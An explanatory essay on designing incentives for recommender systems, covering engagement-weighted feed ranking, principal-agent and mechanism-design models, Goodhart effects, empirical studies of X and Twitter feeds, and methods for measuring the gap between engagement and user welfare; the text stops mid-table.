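# Designing incentives for recommender systems that optimise engagement instead of user welfare

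## The parties to a recommender system and what each is rewarded for

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. YouTube uses one to suggest videos, Facebook and X use them to order posts, and Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale example in the late 1990s to suggest purchases. A media platform is the company that runs such a system, and it usually earns its money from advertising. The system connects users, who spend their time on what it shows them, with creators, meaning anyone who makes content and gains when the system recommends it.

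*User welfare* is the total value users get from what they see, by their own considered judgement, minus the value of what they could otherwise have done with that time. Platforms cannot observe it directly, but they can observe clicks, likes and watch time, and they build their systems to raise those. A measured behaviour used to stand in for what users value is called a *proxy*, or engagement metric. Because the proxy determines whose work people see, creators adapt to it. Some of the effort they put into raising it benefits users (*quality*), and some harms them (*gaming*). For example, a clearer explanation and a misleading thumbnail can both win more clicks. The design problem is to choose what to measure, and how to reward it with attention or money, so that creators and the platform benefit from serving users.

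### How a feed gets its order

Nearly every social media feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). When a user opens the app, the system narrows the available posts to hundreds or thousands of candidates. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, based mostly on how similar users behaved towards similar posts. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the products for each candidate and sorts the candidates by their totals.

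X (2026) documents its For You feed in just these terms. Its model predicts welcome actions such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and following the author, and unwelcome ones such as muting, blocking and reporting. For user $u$ and post $i$ the score is

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(u,i)$$

where $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$ on the post, and $w_k$ is the weight X has given that action. Unwelcome actions carry negative weights.

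X published more of its ranking code on 13 August 2026, Engadget reported (Bell, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of that code whose author used AI to help read it, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report. Social Media Today gave the same figures for replies and copied links.

To see how such weights affect ranking, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, 1% of replying, 0.1% of copying the link and 0.01% of reporting it. Post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.0234 = 0.0966. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.02% of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.02 − 0.0468 = 0.1432. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so one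 report does not cancel 468 likes. Because reports are rare, their predicted probability needs a very large weight to affect the order.

### Why platforms stopped relying on ratings

Early recommenders relied on users' stated opinions. Netflix once ranked films by the one-to-five rating it expected a user to give, and in 2006 it released 100 million ratings from half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best prediction algorithm. It has since adopted a more complex approach. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their system on watches rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record on over half a million videos, which is more than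 anyone would rate.

A platform can also observe users' behaviour immediately and link it to a single post. It may care whether users come back next year, but it has no good way to trace that outcome to one ranking decision.

YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when clickbait thumbnails had become so common that it switched to expected watch time. Watch time is also flawed, since people spend time on things they later regret. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for them.

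### Who relies on whom

When economists describe delegation, the *principal* is the party that sets the rewards, and the *agent* is the party whose actions or information the principal cannot fully observe. With *hidden action*, the principal sees a result but not what the agent did to produce it. For example, a video platform knows that viewers stayed for nine minutes, but not whether the creator spent the week on research or on padding the script. With *hidden information*, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. For instance, only the creator knows that a documentary would take her forty hours and a reaction clip two.

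Users rely on the platform to choose for them, which makes them the principal and the platform the agent. They cannot see which candidates the system passed over, what weights it used or what the company was trying to achieve. Their only real way to reward or punish the platform is to stay or leave, which gives it imprecise feedback. Narayanan describes a user who enjoys an app for six months and then decides that it has brought no lasting benefit. By then the platform has made many changes, and it cannot tell which one drove the user away.

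The platform in turn relies on its ranking model. The platform is the principal, but the model is an agent only by analogy, since it gives up nothing by working and cannot quit. As with a real agent, the platform cannot fully observe what the model does. Engineers set an objective, the model finds whatever patterns raise it, and the side effects show up later, if at all. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions", which was meant to favour friends and family over media and brands and weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. Divisive and outrage-provoking posts gained reach instead, and in 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high, and Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired as well, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he says nobody outside Facebook can be sure without more internal documents.

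Users and the platform are both principals who depend on creators, the agents at the end of the chain. The platform sets creators' reward, much of which is *exposure*, the user attention that the ranking gives to a creator's content. Exposure is a reward even when no money changes hands. Neither users nor the platform can see how a creator divides effort between quality and gaming, or what she could have made and how much effort and money it would have taken.

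The platform also has information that creators lack. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by the Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, gives the example of a creator whose work finds no audience. There may be no demand for that kind of content, her work may be poor, or too many others may offer the same thing. Each cause calls for a different response, but she usually cannot tell which one applies, while the platform often can. The paper proposes that platforms share some of this knowledge, for instance by pointing creators towards audiences that too few people serve. It also notes that advice to one creator can undercut the same advice to another, and that a creator who receives a hint may wait in the hope that a rival will move first.

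### The vocabulary of rules and responses

A *mechanism* is a rule, announced in advance, that turns reports or measured results into recommendations and payments. For example, a video platform might promise to rank videos by watch time and pay a fixed sum per thousand minutes watched. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each party does best for itself by acting or reporting as its designer intends. The watch-time rule is not incentive compatible if creators earn more by stretching a five-minute video to twelve minutes than by improving it.

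The *participation constraint*, also called individual rationality, requires that each party be at least as well off joining as staying out. If a creator could earn $500 a month after costs on a rival site, this platform must let her earn at least as much after costs. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. If every cooking channel makes twelve-minute videos, and any channel that switched to five-minute videos on its own would lose exposure, the long videos are an equilibrium, even if viewers and channels would all prefer short ones.

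An example in Boutilier and colleagues, based on earlier work by Mladenov, shows how recommending the best match to each user can leave users worse off as a group. There are two creators and eight users. Five users are closer in taste to creator P1 and three to P2. Each creator has a participation constraint and quits after drawing fewer than four users in a period. If the system sends everyone to their best match, P2 gets only three users and leaves, and all eight users get P1 from then on. This outcome is an equilibrium, but it is bad for the three users who preferred P2. If the system instead sends P2 one of P1's users who is nearly indifferent between the two, each creator has four users and both stay. Say that she loses 0.1 units of value per period by the switch, and that each of P2's three users would lose 0.6 if P2 left. Switching her then prevents a total loss of 1.8 units per period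 in exchange for a loss of 0.1.

The example leaves out rival platforms, strategic creators and any doubt about what users like, but it is enough to refute the idea that a platform can serve its users by optimising for each one separately.

### Recommendation as mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for self-interested parties who hold private information. Boutilier and colleagues approach it from an imaginary recommender that knows every user's tastes, can have any creator make anything, and wants only to maximise users' total value. Remove the knowledge and the control, and what remains is close to the classical problem. In that problem each agent has a utility function $u_g$, which assigns a value to every outcome $o$ and which the designer does not know. A *social choice function* $C$ states how good an outcome is overall, given everyone's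 utilities. The designer wants the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(\mathbf{u}, o) \mid a\,]$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ collects all the utility functions, and must learn enough about $\mathbf{u}$ to find it. The elements correspond as follows.

| Classical element | In a recommender system |
|---|---|
| Agents | Users and creators; also advertisers, vendors and regulators |
| Private information | Users' tastes; creators' skills, costs and beliefs |
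| The designer's action | The recommendations to all users jointly, over time |
| The agents' strategies | What users watch and how they react; what creators make |
| Outcome | For a user, the stream of items consumed; for a creator, the engagement received |
| Social choice function | The chosen trade-off between users, between creators, and between both groups |

The last row is the most useful in practice, because a platform applying it must state how much weight each party's gain receives. The theory cannot determine those weights, and it does not require a platform to include user welfare in $C$ at all. Boutilier and colleagues present a research agenda, and say that few if any large platforms optimise across the whole ecosystem.

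The classical method fails because of limits on what users can report. Its central tool is the *revelation principle*. If any mechanism can achieve a given social choice function, so can one that asks all agents for their private information and gives them no reason to lie. If an agent with preferences $t$ does best by playing strategy $s(t)$ in the original mechanism, a new mechanism can ask for $t$ and play $s(t)$ on the agent's behalf. Reporting $t'$ instead would only produce $s(t')$, which the agent could have played in the original mechanism but had no reason to. Designers can therefore restrict their search to mechanisms that ask for the truth.

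A user of a video platform could not fully describe her preferences, even if she answered honestly. She has never heard of most of the videos. The value of a video also depends on what she has already watched, so she would have to rank whole sequences, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten videos from a hundred. People misjudge their own preferences even in simple settings, and their tastes form and change as they use the system. Answering questions also takes time and attention. Recommenders therefore have to rely on partial and indirect evidence, such as what people watch, how they react to unfamiliar items, and how they answer an occasional direct question.

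Classical mechanism design also assumes that all parties reason perfectly about one another, which is less realistic for recommender systems. Boutilier and colleagues expect users mostly to pick what they like and creators to be much more calculating, which suggests that a designer should worry mainly about gaming by creators. Recommender systems also often operate without payments. In advertising auctions, where mechanism design has had its greatest success with online platforms, bids put every advertiser's gain on a single scale. A ranking that rewards creators only with exposure has no such scale, and without payments, classical impossibility theorems limit what any mechanism can achieve.

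### What the designer can change

Changing the signal weights is the most direct way to change what a recommender promotes. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that spread by making people angry. X responded by raising the reply weight for posts by friends. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, as quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). According to the walk-through of the code, however, X added 15 points to the usual 5, making the weight four times as large. Bier also said that ragebait had fallen sharply. Engadget's reporter saw no such fall in their own feed, but neither remark is a measurement.

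Exposure rules adjust the order of posts after the system scores them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X multiplied the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and the fourth by 0.34, with a minimum multiplier of 0.25. In the worked example above, if post B were its author's second post, its score would drop to 0.0895 and it would rank below post A. X also multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and it could move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place.

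Besides showing creators' work in the feed, platforms pay them cash. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the kind of payment rule that platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Meta widely use. Under this rule, a creator's reward never rises because a rival's content has improved, and the total paid to all creators rises whenever any of them makes their content more relevant.

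User controls, such as a "not interested" button, let people correct the feed. Twitter gave negative feedback a high weight in the formula it released in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this as a way for users to teach the system, but argued that explicit and intuitive controls would be far better.

Platforms can use surveys to ask users for a judgement instead of inferring one, and X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. Collecting the answers doesn't commit a platform to acting on them. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys to train a model that identified posts users thought were "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people then opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

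### The order of decisions

The platform first chooses its objective and sets the weights, exposure rules and payments. Creators, who know their own skills and costs, then decide whether to take part. Those who do choose a subject and divide their effort between improving quality and gaming the system. A user then opens the app, receives a ranked feed, and watches, skips, replies or complains. The platform records this behaviour, allocates exposure and payments accordingly, and retrains its model on the new data.

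A designer has to reason through this sequence backwards, first predicting the content $e^*(w)$ that creators will make under weights $w$, then choosing the $w$ that gives users the most value when the content is $e^*(w)$. Weights that would be best for last month's videos can be poor once creators respond to them.

The sequence also repeats, and the platform can change the rule between rounds. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of X's public code in December 2026, Mick lists five successive weights for a predicted "not interested": −43.2 in August, then −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The same release checks for labels on posts that fish for replies, and X says such posts get no credit for their predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was already in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. A creator planning a series for next spring has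 to guess which rule will apply then.

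## Measuring how far engagement departs from what users value

Platforms cannot observe user welfare directly, so they usually infer what people want from what they choose, an inference economists call *revealed preference*. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) asked when this inference fails. The platform in their model wants only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it can observe only their behaviour.

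### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host whose guest has just finished a bowl of potato chips. The guest might like a refill, or she might be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from her eating. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

In the model, an impulsive System 1 and a reflective System 2 share one user. System 1 reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so utility in the model corresponds to user welfare. Three numbers describe the content:

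- *Value*, $\bar v$, is what an average item is worth to System 2 while it is still interested.
- *Span*, $q$, is the probability, after each item, that System 2 wants another.
- *Moreishness*, $p$, is the probability that an item hooks System 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

A fourth number, $W$, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

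A session then has two phases. While System 2 is interested, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item. Once System 2 has had enough, she still cannot leave until an item fails to hook System 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs her $W$. Expected engagement $T$ (items per session) and expected utility $S$ are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

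If the second expression is negative, System 2 never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, so that System 2 wants five items on average. The platform then tries increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

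Sessions nearly triple in length, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks when utility has fallen to zero. If the platform had instead kept $p$ at zero and found content with a longer span, $q = 8/9$, it would have recorded the same session length of nine items, but utility would have been 18 instead of 6.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If value rises with moreishness, for example as $\bar v = 3 + p$, utility rises from 10 to about 11.5 at $p = 0.55$, where sessions last a little over six items. Engagement keeps growing until $p$ is about 0.94, where sessions last almost 20 items and are worth nothing to the user.

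Whatever mix of content is available, engagement and utility can peak at different content for only two reasons. Either the most engaging content is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value. A ten-part tutorial where one short video would have done is an example of the latter. Conversely, engagement is a safe target if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If moreishness never exceeds $a$ and value stays within $b$ of some level $v_0$, maximising engagement costs the user at most

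$$2b\,\mathbb{E}[T_S] + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a},$$

where $T_S$ is session length under the content that is best for her. With $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.1$, $v_0 = 3$ and sessions of five items, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of roughly 10.

The model assumes that users correctly anticipate what a visit will be worth, and it leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues say may play a major role in overuse. Its main lesson, that a platform cannot tell good engagement from bad by measuring engagement more precisely, doesn't depend on those details.

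### What happens to the things a proxy omits

A proxy can also mislead because it covers only part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a recommender whose designer values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The example represents limited attention and screen space by requiring the squares of these four quantities to add up to no more than 100.

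Suppose a feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The platform optimises only revenue and engagement quality, which lowers the other two equally. The total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four stand at 5. The proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, is then at 10 and can still rise. By the time those two reach 7, the others have dropped to 1 and the total is back to 16. If the others cannot go below zero, the process ends when they reach it, with a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1.

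Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. People value $L$ attributes, more of each is better, and the proxy rises with some of them but omits at least one. Then for any level of utility $u$, however low, full optimisation of the proxy drives utility down to $u$ or below, provided that two conditions hold:

1. For every utility level, the set of states that are feasible and at least that good is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Steadily diminishing returns on every attribute, relative to its cost, are enough to ensure this under some technical conditions.
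2. An omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with utility of at least $u$. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees up room to raise a counted one. The new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy, so its utility must be below $u$. Any state that maximises the proxy scores at least as high as this new state, so its utility must also be below $u$.

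The second condition is doubtful for a single user. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user quits once her utility reaches zero, so it falls no further. Community well-being has no such lower limit, because a feed can harm people who never open the app.

The same paper gives conditions under which an incomplete proxy is safe. If the omitted attributes stay at their starting levels, and the proxy values the others correctly given those starting levels, any increase in the proxy also increases utility. But it is hard to hold a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant. Alternatively, the proxy can cover the attributes that people currently care about most relative to the resources needed to improve them. Small improvements in the proxy then raise utility, as long as the optimiser reduces omitted attributes only when that increases included ones. The designer can repeat this with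 an updated proxy if the system does not change the world too much between updates. To know when an update is due, a platform has to measure diversity and well-being even if it never ranks by them.

### When a close proxy stops working

These results are forms of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that how badly a measure fails as a target depends on how often it has very large errors.

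El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it. Selecting the top few per cent of items by $M$ favours both good items and items with large positive errors. If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow a normal distribution, $M$ becomes less informative about $G$ only very slowly as selection tightens. If $G$ has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the average true value of the selected items rises and then levels off. They call this a *weak* Goodhart effect, because further selection neither helps nor harms. If the errors instead follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, the effect is *strong*: $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top items, so further selection does harm.

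A numerical example shows why the reversal happens. Suppose true value lies between 0 and 1, and an item needs a measured score of at least 10 to be selected. A worthless item (value 0) then needs an error of at least 10, and an excellent one (value 1) needs an error of at least 9. If errors follow a power law with exponent 3.5, those above a high threshold average 1.67 times that threshold. The selected worthless items therefore score 16.7 on average, while the selected excellent ones score 16.

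El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, under power-law errors, trouble can begin once the selected fraction falls below about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% is risky, and with 0.99 the limit is 14%. A feed that shows ten posts out of a thousand candidates selects 1%, which would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to pick one item in a billion.

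In a real feed the errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, since clickbait is designed to score better than it deserves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and uses stricter definitions. An effect is *benign* if the proxy stops being informative but the goal still rises to its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* only if the goal falls to its minimum. The paper finds that when goal and error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign even if the two are related. It also constructs a case in which heavy-tailed errors are largest on the worst items and the goal falls to its minimum. In that example the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail doesn't by itself show how bad the damage will be.

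Neither pair of authors measured the errors of a real feed. Doing so requires asking users what they think of what they see.

### What studies of real feeds have found

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without labels. Each person rated both sets, so the study compared the two within each person rather than between randomly assigned groups.

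Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones did (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore had some value as a proxy for what people wanted to see, but it failed for political tweets, which an average over all tweets would have hidden. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

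Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with users' values instead of with their opinions of single posts. They asked 715 American X users how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified among those posts correlated with users' own values at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

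Their data also suggest that the problem lies with replies, which X weights far more heavily than likes. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly did, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, probably because people often reply to argue. The evidence on engagement is thin, with 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test.

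An experiment can go further by changing what people receive. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both answers, then randomly assigned 6,488 new participants to a recommendation based on actual preferences, one based on ideal preferences, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen it.

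| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service based on ideal preferences. The rise in intended reuse is small, and a stated intention after one article is weak evidence of what someone will do over a year. The conflict between enjoyment and feeling better off is more striking. A platform that surveyed only enjoyment would have concluded that clicks reflected what users value.

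Other researchers have re-ranked live feeds towards goals they chose. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) raised or lowered posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes in the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days. According to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the effect was about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale of how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

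In a much larger trial, Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, one added news from credible sources, and one showed posts that contradict political stereotypes. Taken together, the alternatives cut an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including 1.5 points on the warmth scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests that X's normal ranking was not maximising time on the site.

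However, an index of positive experiences reported by users fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, and well-being did not change. Lower polarization may be good for society without improving user welfare, so a platform that replaces engagement with a goal chosen by experts still has to check what users think. The trial could change feeds only on desktop computers, and creators did not adapt their content to it, so a full launch could have larger or different effects.

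### Whether stated preferences are any better

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and their answers may not predict what they do. The view that a user's survey answers should override their enjoyment of a scandal story is also a philosophical assumption, not an empirical finding.

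In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of them came from the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might give a better result. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets did improve the result.

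Stated preferences can drift as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user who tells an algorithm whether the next item should be higher or lower on some scale, and whose answers gradually shift towards what she has already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a test that underestimated this shift. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that did best on the test had a true score of 986, while the best available was 56,539. They do not offer this as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that asking users what they want does not protect them if the feed has already shaped their answers.

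The usual reply is that a platform can use both clicks and survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that adding surveys about single items to a ranking can improve user retention. This is expert testimony rather than a published trial, but it counters the claim that survey answers are unrelated to behaviour. The two sources also have different biases. Clicks reflect impulses, while survey answers reflect self-image and who chooses to respond, so a result found in both is more credible.

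Some methods try to get more considered answers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young American adults to arrange news feeds for imagined people and explain their trade-offs. This draws out people's reasons, though what someone thinks a stranger should read may differ from what she wants for herself.

On balance, the case for surveys is stronger when they are used to check engagement than when they are used as a ranking target. Predictions of survey answers also contain errors, so a platform that ranks by them and selects the top 1% of items will favour items whose scores are too high. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using a small amount of survey data to find out where engagement can be trusted. Platforms still have to decide separately how much weight to give survey answers in the ranking.

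### A procedure for measuring the gap

No single measure captures user welfare, so a platform needs several with different weaknesses.

1. **Survey single items.** Ask about randomly chosen items, including some that the ranking placed low. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, because every question interrupts the viewer. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would get one question. Some users should instead get a question about whether the item left them better off, given what Khambatta and colleagues found. Item surveys miss the people who ignore them. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points to a partial remedy, which is to model how likely each user is to respond and correct for it. They also miss accumulation, since each of forty videos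 can be satisfying while the evening as a whole is not. And users who know that their answers steer the feed may answer strategically.

2. **Plot ratings against engagement.** Sort the surveyed items by predicted engagement and average the ratings in each band, with narrow bands at the top. Ratings that level off suggest a weak Goodhart effect, and ratings that fall suggest a strong one. Do this separately for politics and other subjects, and for likes, replies and watch time. Compare videos only with others of similar length, because longer videos collect more watch time whether or not people like them. A random sample will contain few items from the top 1%, so the survey has to oversample them.

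3. **Survey whole sessions.** Ask people how long they meant to stay and compare this with how long they did. In the first worked example, at $p = 0.8$, the answers would be five items and nine. Then plot satisfaction against session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. Inserting a suggested break for a random group gives a further test, because many people leaving at the break is a sign of moreish content. These measures miss everyone who stayed away. They also make a poor target, since an app that nobody opens causes no regret.

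4. **Keep a holdout.** Leave a random group of users on a different ranking, such as a chronological one or one based on surveys, and give both groups the same surveys. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change, so a two-week test is too short. A small holdout cannot show what creators would make if the other ranking applied to everyone. A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because the algorithm has influenced whom people follow.

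5. **Count who comes back.** Track the share of users who return each day, week and month, separately from the time spent by those who do. In the worked example with $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, anyone whose time is worth less than 3 per item opens the app when moreishness is zero. At $p = 0.8$, only those whose time is worth less than about 1.67 still do. Average time per active user rises while the people with the best alternatives leave, so a report on active users alone would look like good news. Retention cannot separate satisfied users from those who return out of habit or because their friends are there.

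6. **Compare results across experiments.** For each past ranking test, record the change in engagement and the change in survey scores. If the two usually move together, the platform can rely on its plentiful behavioural data. If tests that raise engagement tend to lower survey scores, Kleinberg and colleagues advise relying on engagement less. This comparison covers only the kinds of change that the platform has already tried, so it needs repeating when a new format or a new source of content arrives.

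## Predicting how creators respond when rewards follow engagement

Predicting how creators will respond to a metric requires a model of how they divide their effort. The standard model comes from the economics of employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure.

Supporters of a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Both effects are real, because pay tied to a measure motivates effort and also directs it towards what is measured.

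### How rewarding one task affects the others

Suppose a creator divides her effort between keeping people watching, which the platform can measure exactly, and checking facts, which it cannot measure at all. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value of a little more of each. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best pay rate on the measured task is then

$$b = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $C$ is the creator's cost of effort and the subscripts denote its second derivatives. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of fact-checking that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and each unit of the first displaces 0.6 of the second, the best rate is 0.4. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the best rate is above 1.

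The best rate can also be zero, even when the measure is accurate. Holmström and Milgrom show this with a homeowner who can check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous or attentive to detail. They assume that the contractor can shift his attention freely between speed and care, a job done with no care is worthless, and he will put in some hours without a bonus. Any bonus for speed draws all his attention to speed. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's instructions.

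Many creators would make some videos without being paid per view, so the last assumption fits them fairly well. The assumption that careless work is worthless is too strong for most entertainment, though it might hold for medical advice. More generally, a platform can encourage work it cannot measure by paying less for whatever competes with that work.

### The best rate for a metric that creators can game

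Gaming is an extra task that the platform would rather creators skipped. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what the principal values, and risk comes from factors that affect the measure but are outside the agent's control. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, credits Baker's work from 1992 onwards with this version of the problem.

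A creator chooses quality $q$ and gaming $g$, which together cost her $q^2/2 + g^2/(2k)$. The larger $k$ is, the cheaper gaming is. The metric is $q + g$, users get a value of $q - dg$, and the platform pays $b$ per unit of the metric. She therefore maximises

$$b(q+g) - \frac{q^2}{2} - \frac{g^2}{2k}$$

and increases each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives $q = b$ and $g = kb$. The payment only moves money from the platform to the creator, so the total surplus is users' value minus her effort cost:

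$$S(b) = (1-dk)\,b - \frac{(1+k)\,b^2}{2}, \qquad b^* = \frac{1-dk}{1+k}.$$

When $dk$ is at least 1, the best rate is zero, because the gaming that pay encourages does at least as much harm as the extra quality does good. With $d = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, the results are as follows.

| Pay rate $b$ | Quality | Gaming | Metric | Value to users | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
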